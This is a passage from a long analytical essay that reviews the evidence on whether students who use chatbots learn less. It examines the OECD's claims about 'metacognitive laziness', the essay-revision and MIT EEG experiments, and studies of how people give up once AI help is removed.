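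But students studying a worked example must still follow each step and understand why it comes next. A student who copies a chatbot's solution into their homework can skip this. Many of the GPT Base students copied solutions, often wrong ones, without working through them, so their lower exam scores are weak evidence against worked examples.

Supporters of desirable difficulties also accept that a task can be too hard. *Contemporary pedagogy?*, a 2023 paper on using theory in teaching, points out that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the knowledge or skill to respond to it. Productive struggle therefore requires a problem the student can make progress on. According to Chen and colleagues, worked examples become redundant as students learn more, and can even get in the way. A full solution may help a student in the first week of algebra but hold the same student back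 a month later.

### Which work the student hands over

Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load, the mental work that the material itself requires, from extraneous load, the unnecessary work created by a task's design. Skulmowski reports that Risko and Gilbert wanted people to offload the extraneous work and keep the intrinsic work. He adds that the two are often hard to separate, so a learner may struggle to offload one without the other.

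For schoolwork, this suggests checking whether the student is handing over the operation that the task should teach. A student who hands it over loses practice in it, while offloading other work may leave more attention for it. *Embodied cognition and STEM learning* gives the example of a student who writes down each step of an algebra problem. Because the equation is on the page, the student doesn't have to keep it in mind, but still decides what to do next.

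The answer also depends on what the student can already do. Someone who can easily solve such equations loses little by handing one over. A beginner may gain from seeing a solution, but only if they study it and then try a similar problem alone.

*Outsourcing cognition*, a 2025 paper, likewise argues that the effects of offloading depend on which mental operations the tool replaces and how many. It calls offloading "assistive" when a tool supports the user's thinking, "substitutive" when it replaces that thinking, and "disruptive" when chronic reliance erodes skills. The last category describes a result, so a teacher cannot use it to decide in advance whether to allow a tool.

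### Calculators, essays and code

A pupil who types 7 × 8 into a calculator during a lesson on multiplication skips the work the lesson is meant to teach. A physics student working out how fast a force of 3,000 newtons accelerates a 1,200-kilogram car has to know that acceleration is force divided by mass. The calculator only does the division, which gives 2.5 metres per second squared. But the student still needs enough sense of number to notice a mistake, such as typing an extra zero and getting 25. An ordinary car can't speed up more than twice as fast as a falling stone.

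A chatbot that outlines a history essay does more harm to learning than the outline's length suggests. Even a 60-word outline for a 1,500-word essay settles which claim to defend, what evidence to use and in what order. A student who fills it in does nearly all the writing but much less of the historical reasoning. In a French class where the aim is to write correct paragraphs, the same outline would do little harm, and the teacher might even supply one. The history student could instead draft an outline first and then compare it with the chatbot's.

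When a chatbot corrects grammar, it leaves the historical argument to the history student but takes away practice that the French student needs. Many history teachers also want their students to write well, so a history student could ask the chatbot to point out mistakes without correcting them. A chatbot asked to correct grammar can still do too much if it rewrites a vague sentence and supplies a claim that the student had not worked out.

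Having a chatbot debug code, or find and fix its errors, can be harmless in a course that does not teach programming. Suppose biology students write a program to model a rabbit population. If it fails because of a missing bracket, a chatbot can add the bracket without doing any of the biology. But if the program runs and the population grows forever, the students may have forgotten that a limited food supply slows growth, and fixing that error requires biology. Students may not know which kind of error they have, so they could ask for a hint about where it is before asking for corrected code.

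To apply the test, someone must know what the task is for. Teachers usually know this, but students may not, and students tend to offload what they find difficult, whether or not it is the point of the task. This is one reason to let a teacher or designer decide how students use a chatbot, as the OECD recommends.

### What a chatbot can take over

Students who use a calculator still have to turn the problem into a calculation. With a search engine, they still have to choose search terms, judge the pages they find and combine the information into an answer. But a student can paste a teacher's whole assignment into a chatbot without rewording it and get back a finished piece of work.

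*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, a 2026 paper, says that when a student asks ChatGPT to summarise a chapter or propose a solution, ChatGPT generates, elaborates and combines ideas, which the student should be practising. Skulmowski similarly argues that, because of generative AI, it may be outdated to think of the internet mainly as a passive store of information. Experiments on saved files and photographs therefore cover only part of what students can now offload.

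As the OECD overview points out, general-purpose chatbots also work across many subjects, answer follow-up questions and usually have free versions. A student can use the same chatbot for an equation, a history essay and a biology program, so a rule that works for calculators in one subject is not enough.

Students can ask a chatbot how to start an assignment, whether their plan makes sense and whether the result is good enough to hand in. The chatbot then takes over some of their planning, monitoring and evaluating. In Risko and Gilbert's account, people decide whether to offload partly by judging their own thinking. Students who leave those judgements to a chatbot may find it harder to recognise which work they should do themselves.

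## Metacognitive laziness and the evidence behind the term

The OECD uses the term "metacognitive laziness" for leaving the planning and checking of one's work to AI. The term comes from an experiment in which Chinese university students revised short essays. The results support the idea less firmly than the OECD volume suggests.

### How students manage their own learning

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the word metacognition in the 1970s. It includes monitoring and evaluating one's own thinking, both during a task and afterwards. Forshaw (2026), in *The Metacognition Paradox*, gives the example of someone who notices during a brainstorm that she is judging ideas too early, and decides to separate generating ideas from judging them.

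Self-regulated learning means using metacognition to reach a learning goal. It works as a cycle. A student revising an essay might go through it like this:

1. Understand the task: she rereads the marking criteria and sees that the essay must connect three topics.
2. Plan: she decides to spend the first 20 minutes on the weakest paragraph.
3. Monitor: she notices that she has read the same page twice without taking it in.
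4. Evaluate: she compares the new paragraph with the criteria.
5. Revise: she rewrites the paragraph, or changes her plan because it isn't working.

Barry Zimmerman's classic model groups these steps into the phases of forethought, performance and self-reflection (Marois, 2026, *Learning and engaging with AI*). Other psychologists divide the cycle differently.

All this takes effort on top of writing the essay. The Australian report *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026) cites research showing that self-regulation adds to a learner's mental load. Students therefore have a reason to skip it whenever something else seems to do the job.

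### What the term means and who coined it

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, define the term as "learners' dependence on AI assistance, offloading metacognitive load", together with a weaker connection between metacognition and the task. It is narrower than cognitive offloading, which includes asking ChatGPT for a synonym. A student who asks ChatGPT whether their essay is good enough, and accepts the answer without rereading the essay, offloads the metacognitive task of evaluating their own work.

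To explain the danger, Fan and colleagues cite earlier research by Alter and others, who found that people reason more analytically when something feels difficult. If a chatbot makes a task feel easy, students may not get the cue to stop and think.

This definition describes a way of working with AI, but the word "laziness" suggests a character trait, and some researchers have widened the definition in that direction. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), a paper on AI hints for programming students, describes metacognitive laziness as a tendency "to avoid and disengage from effortful learning processes", which would cover a student who doesn't do the reading. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *How is metacognitive laziness with AI mediated by groups?*, finds the concept useful but dislikes the name.

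The OECD volume credits the term to two different papers. In the overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal attribute it to a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues on how students seek help, while in chapter 2 Gašević and Yan attribute it to Fan and colleagues. Chapter 2 is right. Fan and colleagues wrote of "what we term metacognitive laziness". Slides for a June 2024 webinar, *Learning and Regulating with ChatGPT* (Fan, 2024), list their paper, with the term in its title, as already under review when the paper on seeking help was still a draft.

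### The essay-revision experiment

Fan and colleagues recruited 117 university students from many disciplines between July and September 2023. Their average age was 22.6, 70% were women, and all spoke English as a second language. In a laboratory, the students spent two hours reading about AI, scaffolding and differentiated teaching, and wrote an English essay of 200 to 400 words on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise it. They could see the marking criteria throughout.

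Nobody had special help with the first draft. For the revision, the researchers assigned students at random to four groups:

- The control group revised alone.
- The ChatGPT group could chat with GPT-4, which already had the reading material, the marking criteria and the student's essay.
- The human expert group could chat online with an experienced teacher of academic writing, who also had the essay.
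- The checklist group could press a button for feedback on grammar, academic style, originality and how well the essay covered the required content.

The researchers restricted ChatGPT to the task and set it up to advise students without writing the essay for them. This made it closer to a chatbot configured for teaching than to a general-purpose model, as the OECD overview calls it. The checklist also ran partly on GPT-4, so the experiment compared different ways of using AI with each other as well as with using no AI.

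### Essay scores, knowledge and motivation

Researchers marked both versions of each essay out of 25. Students also took a test on AI in education before and after the task, and a transfer test on AI in healthcare afterwards. The average scores were:

| Group | First essay | Revised essay | Gain | Knowledge test, before and after | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (27 students) | 14.7 | 16.3 | 1.6 | 49%, 69% | 79% |
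| ChatGPT (35) | 13.5 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 48%, 67% | 78% |
| Human expert (25) | 14.9 | 16.4 | 1.5 | 53%, 66% | 77% |
| Checklist (30) | 14.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 46%, 62% | 78% |

The checklist group's score of 15.8 is its first score plus its reported gain, because the paper's appendix repeats the first score where the later one should be. A few students missed one or more of the tests.

The ChatGPT group improved by about 2 points more than each of the other groups, and these differences were statistically significant. But it started lowest, and students who score low the first time tend to move closer to the average the second time. Its revised essays scored only 0.8 points higher than the control group's, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The evidence that ChatGPT produced better essays is therefore weaker than the gains alone suggest.

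Scores rose in every group, by an average of 14 to 20 percentage points, although according to the OECD overview knowledge gains "did not improve". The ChatGPT group gained almost exactly as much as the control group, so the experiment found no extra learning with ChatGPT and no loss.

The experiment could also easily have missed a loss in learning. All the students read about the subject for two hours before the groups got different help, so much of their learning probably came from that reading. The difference between the ChatGPT and control groups has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. A loss as large as the one in the Türkiye trial would be about 3 points on this test, too small for the experiment to detect.

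The tests also did not cover what students were practising. Students spent the hour revising an essay, but the test questions were about AI, such as what artificial general intelligence is. To find out whether ChatGPT users had learned less about revising, the researchers would have had to give everyone a second essay to revise alone.

Motivation did not differ significantly between the groups. On a questionnaire about the task, interest and enjoyment averaged 3.5 in the ChatGPT group and 3.3 in the control group, while effort averaged 3.9 and 3.8. Students who used ChatGPT did not feel they had tried less hard. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) nevertheless cites this experiment to support the claim that offloading metacognition can stunt intrinsic motivation.

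### What the logs recorded

The evidence for metacognitive laziness comes from records of what students did on screen. Software logged their page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes, then sorted these into actions and the actions into learning processes. Opening the instructions or the marking criteria counted as orientation, meaning understanding the task. Using a planning tool usually counted as planning, and looking at the timer counted as monitoring. Going from the essay to the criteria and back counted as evaluation.

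During the revision, ChatGPT users showed no significant drop in any of the four metacognitive processes compared with the control group, who worked alone. They did more orientation and did not differ significantly in planning, monitoring or evaluation. Only the checklist group showed a significant rise in evaluation. ChatGPT users did read less of the source material than the control group, but so did students who had a human expert.

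Even the checklist group's lead in evaluation is partly a result of the coding. The software counted a move from the essay to the checklist as evaluation, but it counted a move to ChatGPT or the human expert as "other", whatever the student asked. Fan's slides list "Could you please evaluate/provide feedback on my essay?" among the things students typed. The software would have counted the same request as metacognition if the student had made it by pressing the checklist button.

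Fan and colleagues relied more on the order of students' actions. They estimated how likely students were to move from one process to another, and highlighted differences of more than 10 percentage points between groups. ChatGPT users kept moving between their essay, ChatGPT and evaluation. Students with a human expert moved more often between their essay and the reading, and between the criteria and evaluation. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for their interpretation, because both groups could ask for help.

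Other explanations are still possible. ChatGPT answered within 10 to 30 seconds. A person who has to think and type may take longer, and students could go back to the reading while they wait. The ChatGPT group was also more likely than the control group or the human expert group to go from planning to reading, which looks like more self-regulation.

Fan and colleagues saw more direct signs of offloading in the laboratory, where some students copied example sentences from ChatGPT into their essays to satisfy the marking criteria, despite the restrictions. They don't report how many did so. They say ChatGPT may "potentially" trigger metacognitive laziness, and list the lack of a targeted measure of it among the study's limitations.

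Later summaries make firmer claims, but they disagree about what the students neglected. The OECD overview names evaluation and orientation, which matches the paper's comparison with the human expert and checklist groups. In chapter 2, Gašević and Yan name self-monitoring and reflection, while Lodge and Loble name planning, monitoring and revision. In the logs, the students did not differ significantly from the control group in planning or monitoring.

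### Asking ChatGPT and asking a person

*Unpacking Help-Seeking Processes through Multimodal Learning Analytics*, by Chen and colleagues, deals with the same kind of task. The OECD overview presents it as a separate study, but Fan's slides list it among the papers from the same experiment, based on recordings of students' screens. It therefore adds detail about those students but does not replicate the finding.

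The researchers started from psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall's 1981 model of help-seeking. In the OECD overview's description of the model, students work out what they need help with, ask for it, evaluate the answer, ask again if necessary, and use what they have learned. Students with the human expert tended to follow this order. Some of those with ChatGPT asked straight away and put the answer directly into their essay, often skipping the diagnosis, the evaluation and the follow-up questions. The overview refers only to "some students" and gives no number, so it is unclear whether most ChatGPT users did this or only a few.

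Skipping the evaluation is the most worrying of these, because a student who never judges an answer can't catch its mistakes or learn much from it. Skipping the diagnosis may matter less. Asking a teacher a vague question can be embarrassing and wastes the teacher's time, so it helps to work out the problem first. Asking ChatGPT has almost none of these drawbacks, and a student can use its reply to find out what the problem is. Fan reports in the slides that students found it socially easier to ask ChatGPT, and suggests that linear models of help-seeking may not fit conversations with AI very well.

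That ease can also help students learn. *Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions* (2025), apparently another paper from the project, suggests that learners may be less hesitant to admit gaps in their knowledge to AI than to a human tutor, and more willing to fill them. In interviews after the experiment, one ChatGPT user described feeling in control, with "greater power of selectivity and decision-making".

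### Laziness, efficiency or trust

Logs can show that a student accepted ChatGPT's advice without checking it, but not why. The student may have been avoiding effort, may have decided that checking wasn't worth the time, or may have believed that ChatGPT judges essays better than they do.

Efficiency is a plausible explanation for students' reliance on ChatGPT. The researchers told them to aim for a higher score, and ChatGPT had access to the criteria. Lodge and Loble argue that leaving the work to AI is a rational choice for a student who wants to finish the task rather than learn from it. If they are right, changing the tasks teachers set and what they reward will work better than telling students to be less lazy.

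The students' trust in ChatGPT is harder to judge. The researchers warned the group using it that its answers might be wrong, but students writing in a second language could still reasonably have preferred ChatGPT's English to their own.

An experiment could separate the three explanations. If researchers planted obvious mistakes in the chatbot's advice, students who had trusted it should start checking. If they announced a second essay to be written without help, students who had been saving time should put more work into understanding the advice. Students who still checked nothing would fit the description of laziness much better.

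The setting limits the conclusion too. The participants were adults who had planned and drafted an essay alone before they used the chatbot. A 14-year-old who opens ChatGPT before reading the question may hand over far more of the planning. The experiment also lasted only one afternoon, while dependence and habit develop over time. In *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, Carrigan (2026) argues for these reasons that researchers cannot adequately study metacognitive laziness through separate tasks they design themselves, and calls for studies that follow students for longer.

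### Attempts to measure it since

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, dismissed metacognitive laziness in April 2025 as one of several "vague and unmeasurable concerns". A year later, Dizon, Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-Driven Metacognitive Offloading*, tried to measure it with a six-item questionnaire, the Metacognitive Laziness Scale. Gašević also co-authored this paper. The team first tested the scale on students in the health professions. AlphaGalileo's press release about the scale, *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the validation as preliminary.

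Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask students about their habits, which can't be observed in a log of a single session. But accurate answers require students to notice when they have stopped monitoring their own work, and those who monitor least may be the worst at noticing. Comparing students' answers with how they use a chatbot would help researchers judge how far to trust the questionnaire.

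*When Do Students Seek AI Help?*, a preprint, found that students asked AI for help mainly on topics they felt they knew little about. Those who scored higher on a reasoning test consulted the chatbot more often but were less likely to hand it the whole task. The researchers conclude that using AI is a sensible way of seeking help and not a fixed trait. Their figures only partly support this. Stable differences between students accounted for almost half the variation in AI use, so some students do seem more inclined to use it than others, whatever the topic.

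Researchers can also examine what students ask, which the coding in the essay experiment left out. *AI-assisted help-seeking trajectories* analysed 1,290 prompts from 71 students on introductory programming courses in Japan and linked them to the code the students submitted. *Dataset of GenAI-Assisted Information Problem Solving in Education* (2026) makes public the conversations, activity logs and scores of 275 students. Other teams could use these records to check whether students who appear to skip evaluation in the logs are in fact discussing the quality of their work with the chatbot.

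### Feedback and marks for the process

In chapter 2 of the OECD volume, Gašević and Yan treat metacognitive laziness as an established risk and propose two responses. One is to give students feedback on how they work. FLoRA, a learning platform from the research project behind the essay experiment, logs and analyzes what students do, then uses a language model to turn the analysis into advice, such as a reminder to check progress against the task. Gašević and Yan report that students tend to follow this advice closely and that their learning strategies improve.

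They also want schools to assess the process as well as the finished work. In their example, medical students question a virtual patient played by GPT and then write a diagnosis. The assessment combines the accuracy of the diagnosis with the conversation and the activity logs. Records of the process were the best single predictor of students' performance.

A conversation with a patient shows much of a student's reasoning, because choosing the next question is part of the skill. Clicks show less, because one student can check an essay carefully in her head without clicking anything, while another can open the marking criteria every ten minutes without reading them. Students would also soon learn to make such clicks if they counted towards grades.

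## Whether chatbots lower mental effort, motivation and engagement

The OECD warned of "disengagement" as well as metacognitive laziness. Disengagement can mean that students think less hard, care less about the work or give up sooner, and the evidence is different for each.

### Three meanings of disengagement

A student can work hard on an essay that bores her, or enjoy a lesson that demands little thought, and in either case she may drop the subject next year. Researchers therefore measure three things separately:

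- Effort is how hard a person thinks during a task. Researchers ask people to rate it, record their pupils or brain activity, or log what they do.
- Motivation is the wish to do the task. Researchers mostly use questionnaires about interest and enjoyment.
- Engagement, in the sense of continued involvement, is whether a person keeps going when the work gets hard and comes back to it later. Researchers count skipped problems or hours of study.

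The OECD uses the words more loosely. Its executive summary describes metacognitive engagement as the "mental processes and effort" that turn answers into understanding, a description mostly about effort. Its January blog post, *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026), discusses perseverance and sustained attention, which are closer to continued involvement.

The main experiments behind the warning measured effort, and a few also measured motivation. The OECD volume's evidence on continued engagement comes mainly from students' own reports.

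### The MIT essay experiment

The OECD's most striking evidence about effort comes from the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. According to the OECD overview, they were students from five universities and had 20 minutes for an essay. The researchers divided them into three groups of 18:

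- The ChatGPT group wrote with ChatGPT.
- The search group used a search engine.
- The "brain-only" group had no tools.

Each participant wrote under the same condition for three sessions, and some returned for a fourth. The sessions spanned four months. Teachers and an AI judge scored the essays, and the researchers interviewed the writers.

The recordings showed the weakest connections between brain areas in the ChatGPT group and the strongest in the brain-only group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and brain-only writers felt the most. According to the OECD overview, the ChatGPT group's essays received good ratings but were more alike.

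In their overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal report that within an hour of writing, only 12% of the ChatGPT group could quote something from their essay, compared with 89% in the other two groups. The 89% matches the paper, in which 16 of the 18 people in each of those groups could quote from their first essay. But no whole number of people out of 18 comes to 12%. In the paper, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote from their essay, which leaves 3, or 17%, still far fewer than in the other groups.

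People remember words they produce themselves better than words they read (the generation effect), so this result would be expected if ChatGPT wrote many of the sentences. The result is weaker evidence about understanding. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to repeat. They also doubt that reciting one sentence shows the kind of learning that matters.

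A better test would be whether students could explain their own argument. The OECD overview says the ChatGPT group was less able to summarise the viewpoint of their essays. But according to Stanković and colleagues, the researchers asked participants about their argument and didn't report the results, so the basis for the OECD's statement is unclear.

The finding on ownership may also have a simple explanation. Participants may have felt that an essay was only partly theirs because a chatbot had written some of it.

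### The session in which writers switched

Eighteen participants returned for the fourth session and wrote on topics they had already written about. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and those who had written without tools now had ChatGPT.

The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity in some frequency ranges, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as "under-engagement". The former brain-only writers remembered more, and their brain activity resembled that of search engine users. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal concluded that "initial cognitive activation is crucial before using GenAI".

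Eighteen people is a small sample for that conclusion. Differences between the groups could also reflect practice, because the former ChatGPT users were writing without tools for the first time in the experiment, while the brain-only group had already done so three times. Nobody kept the same tool for a familiar topic, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of seeing a topic again.

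Even the recall results are uncertain. Stanković and colleagues found that the study's results section reports more accurate quoting by the former ChatGPT users, but its discussion section reports less accurate quoting.

Participants in the experiment wrote complete essays alone in earlier sessions and then wrote new ones with ChatGPT. The experiment did not test drafting an essay before opening ChatGPT, though a teacher might take the OECD's conclusion as advice to have students do this.

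### What weaker connectivity can show

Kosmyna and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They measured connectivity, the statistical relation between the signals at two electrodes, in several frequency bands.

Weaker connectivity can show that people's brains worked differently while they wrote with ChatGPT. The OECD overview interprets the change as a shift from generating content to supervising what the AI generates. This is plausible, since checking a paragraph differs from composing one. But EEG during a task cannot show how much someone learned, or whether using ChatGPT for months changes the brain.

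Brain connectivity is at best an indirect measure of effort. Stanković and colleagues note that it can also vary because people shift their attention, change strategy or are less motivated.

The researchers called a connection significant if it was stronger in one group than in another. This adds to the difficulty, because a group with few such connections can still have strong connections overall. The pattern was also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. By this count, the ChatGPT group had more engagement than the brain-only group in the beta band, and stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands.

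Stanković and colleagues object mainly to the sample size of 54. They calculate that the experiment needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers settle for an 80% chance, which requires fewer people, but 54 is still small for the number of comparisons. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, about 50 of 1,000 tests would come out significant at the usual 5% threshold. They corrected for this but did not explain clearly how.

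These objections weaken the EEG findings much more than the finding on recall. The difference in recall, 3 people against 16 in groups of 18, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to write that chatbots make people "dumb" and to avoid words such as "harm" and "passivity". They said they had released the paper before peer review to get feedback quickly, and pointed to the limitations they had listed. The FAQ predates the 2026 commentary and does not answer its statistical criticisms. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, scientists also warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

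### Chatbots compared with web search

In the MIT experiment, participants who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tools. Stanković and colleagues argue that this contradicts the idea that delegating work to a tool always harms people's thinking. The search users could probably quote their essays because they still had to write them.

In chapter 2 of the OECD volume, Gašević and Yan describe a 2024 experiment by Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, in which students investigated a scientific question with either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT users had a significantly lower mental load but gave worse reasons for their final recommendations.

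A good worked example also lowers cognitive load, so it is the students' weaker reasoning, rather than the lower load, that suggests they skipped useful thinking. The weaker reasoning also conflicts with the first premise of the OECD's argument, since ChatGPT made these students' work worse while they had access to it.

The largest comparison is Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from either a chatbot or a web search, then wrote advice on it, such as to a friend. They could search or ask questions for as long as they liked.

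Those who used a chatbot felt they had learned less, unlike the GPT Base students in Türkiye. They also put less effort into writing the advice. Their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic, according to Melumad's account, quoted in Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025).

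Melumad and Yun argue that people learn less deeply from a chatbot because it gives them a finished summary, while a web search leaves them to find sources and combine them. They found that chatbot users had shallower knowledge even when the core facts were the same in both, so the difference was not simply due to receiving less information.

Chatbot users put less effort into writing the advice, which suggests that a chatbot's effect can carry over to the next task. But participants wrote soon after learning, so the advice does not show how much they would remember a month later. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice and that the early experiments used hypothetical situations. The result was the same in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally.

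The news agency dpa added this research to its story on the OECD's warning. According to the version GovTech published, AI leads to "no more than skin-deep knowledge", and what people learn soon turns "passive". Melumad and Yun claimed, more modestly, that people risk learning less deeply from a chatbot because reading a summary is a more passive way to learn. They did not claim that the knowledge fades or changes afterwards.

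### Motivation

The OECD's sources provide stronger evidence that chatbots lower effort than that they lower motivation. In the Chinese essay experiment, motivation did not differ significantly between the groups. In a Harvard trial, physics students who learned from an AI tutor reported more motivation and engagement than students in a class. The OECD overview also describes a Chinese reading tool, configured for problem-based learning, that increased students' motivation compared with conventional teaching.

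The last two results come from educational tools, and the Chinese essay experiment was short and used a restricted version of ChatGPT. The evidence therefore does not rule out that general-purpose chatbots reduce motivation over a school year, but it does not support dpa's report of "disinterest" either.

In the first session of the MIT experiment, brain-only writers were less satisfied with their essays than the other groups. Their satisfaction rose later but never reached the search group's level, although the paper's discussion says that the brain-only group was more satisfied. These results are a reason to doubt that people enjoy work more when they do it without help, though being satisfied with an essay is not the same as wanting to write another.

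These questionnaires also don't measure whether enjoying mathematics with a chatbot makes students enjoy it less without one. To find out, researchers have to take the chatbot away.

### Giving up after losing the chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. It appeared three months after the OECD's warning.

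In the first experiment, participants solved 15 fraction problems. The easiest were like 5/6 − 1/3, and the hardest were like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). For the first 12 problems, half the participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed GPT-5 without warning for the last three problems. The control group worked alone throughout.

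Participants could skip any problem. They knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on their score. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign that someone had chosen not to try.

The second experiment repeated the first with some changes, and the third used reading comprehension questions. On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, the results were:

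| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Problems solved (AI, control) | Problems skipped (AI, control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| 2: fractions | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| 3: reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment exaggerates the harm, as Liu and colleagues recognised. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed people who were weak at fractions from the control group, but such people in the AI group could copy enough of the AI's answers to stay in. The rule excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group.

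In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, and took it away at the same point. With these corrections, the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping fell from 9 points to 3. The second experiment is more reliable, and it provides only weak evidence that people gave up more.

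The Türkiye trial left open whether a chatbot does harm even when it gives correct answers. In this study, GPT-5 had the correct solutions, but people who had used it still solved fewer problems afterwards, by 0.20 standard deviations, about as much as in Türkiye. The close match is partly luck, because the participants and tasks were very different, but the result shows that a chatbot can lower later scores without misleading anyone.

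### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5, and compared their results on the last three problems:

| Use of GPT-5 | People | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

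People who mainly wanted answers solved the fewest problems and skipped the most. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. This fits the view that the harm comes from having the chatbot do the work rather than from having one available.

But people chose how to use GPT-5, and the table suggests that different kinds of people made different choices. Those who never used it worked alone, like the control group, yet they solved 89% of the problems, compared with the control group's 77%. They were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, and the people who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less determined. The groups did not differ significantly on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

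### Whether skipping shows a loss of motivation

Liu and colleagues call skipping a measure of motivation and persistence that is independent of ability. This is doubtful because people who have copied 12 answers have practised less, so they find the next problem harder and have more reason to skip it. Some may also have been annoyed that the help disappeared without warning. To separate these explanations, researchers could warn participants that the help will end, or finish with problems so easy that practice makes no difference.

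The researchers suggest two reasons why people might really become less persistent. When a chatbot finishes tasks in seconds, people may get used to that speed, and working alone then feels slower and harder. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they are capable of, and so give up on problems they could solve. Each time they hand over a task, they are more tempted to hand over the next one.

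The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, with the test immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use. Their participants were also adults with no particular reason to learn fractions, so they had less reason to keep trying than a student with an exam next week.

### Involvement over longer periods

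The OECD volume has some evidence on engagement outside the laboratory, but it is hard to interpret. Gašević and Yan cite research by Abbas and colleagues on nearly 500 university students, which found that those who used ChatGPT more also procrastinated more. ChatGPT may have encouraged them to put work off, or they may have needed it more because they had started late. The same research found that students used ChatGPT more when they were short of time, which fits the second explanation.

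Gašević and Yan also describe a year-long study by Xie and colleagues, in which the results depended on what people wanted from a chatbot. More frequent use was associated with less independence in learning among those who only wanted knowledge, while a sense of social presence was associated with more independence among those looking for company.

Records of study time don't rely on what students say about themselves. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years with an adaptive tutor, software that adjusts exercises to the student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI can easily do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. They may have cared less about the work, or they may have wanted to finish it quickly and found a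 way. The time records don't show which, but either way the students got less practice.

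## From short experiments to long-term learning

The OECD's warning about skills "in the long run" concerns students who repeatedly hand over their work to chatbots, since a student who learns little from one evening's homework can catch up the following week. But most of the evidence in January 2026 came from very short interventions, as Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal acknowledged. A research review by Microsoft (2025) likewise found no long-term data on learning outcomes and few studies in schools.

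That same month, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, went further, concluding in *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. Its researchers interviewed students, parents, teachers and technology experts in 50 countries and reviewed several hundred studies. They called the project a premortem, an attempt to foresee how something could fail. Interviews can reveal harms that experiments miss, but they cannot measure how much students would have learned without AI.

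### What the long-term claim assumes

In the Türkiye trial, students took their exams straight after practising. Extending a result like that to years of schooling requires three assumptions.

One assumption in applying short experiments to long-term learning is that the habit of handing over tasks lasts. The persistence experiments suggest that people who hand over one task are more tempted to hand over the next, but those experiments took about 15 minutes. A student might rely on a chatbot during a busy month and then stop.

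Another possibility is that the losses accumulate. Suppose a student learns 10% less than she otherwise would in every topic. After ten topics she has missed ten times as much as after one, but she is still only 10% behind. That percentage grows only if gaps in one topic make the next one harder, which economists call dynamic complementarity. She may also recover some of the loss when she revises for a final exam.

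The last assumption is that students and teachers won't adapt. Students who do badly in an exam may change how they study, and teachers may move written work into the classroom or give homework less weight.

### Chatbot use among 15-year-olds

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in science, mathematics and reading every few years. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, the first round since ChatGPT's release, and the OECD published the results on 8 September 2026. The chapter on AI, the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, covers four questions. Students said how often they used chatbots for these purposes:

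- to summarise a text they had to read
- to do preliminary research on a new topic
- to draft text for a writing assignment
- to help them learn

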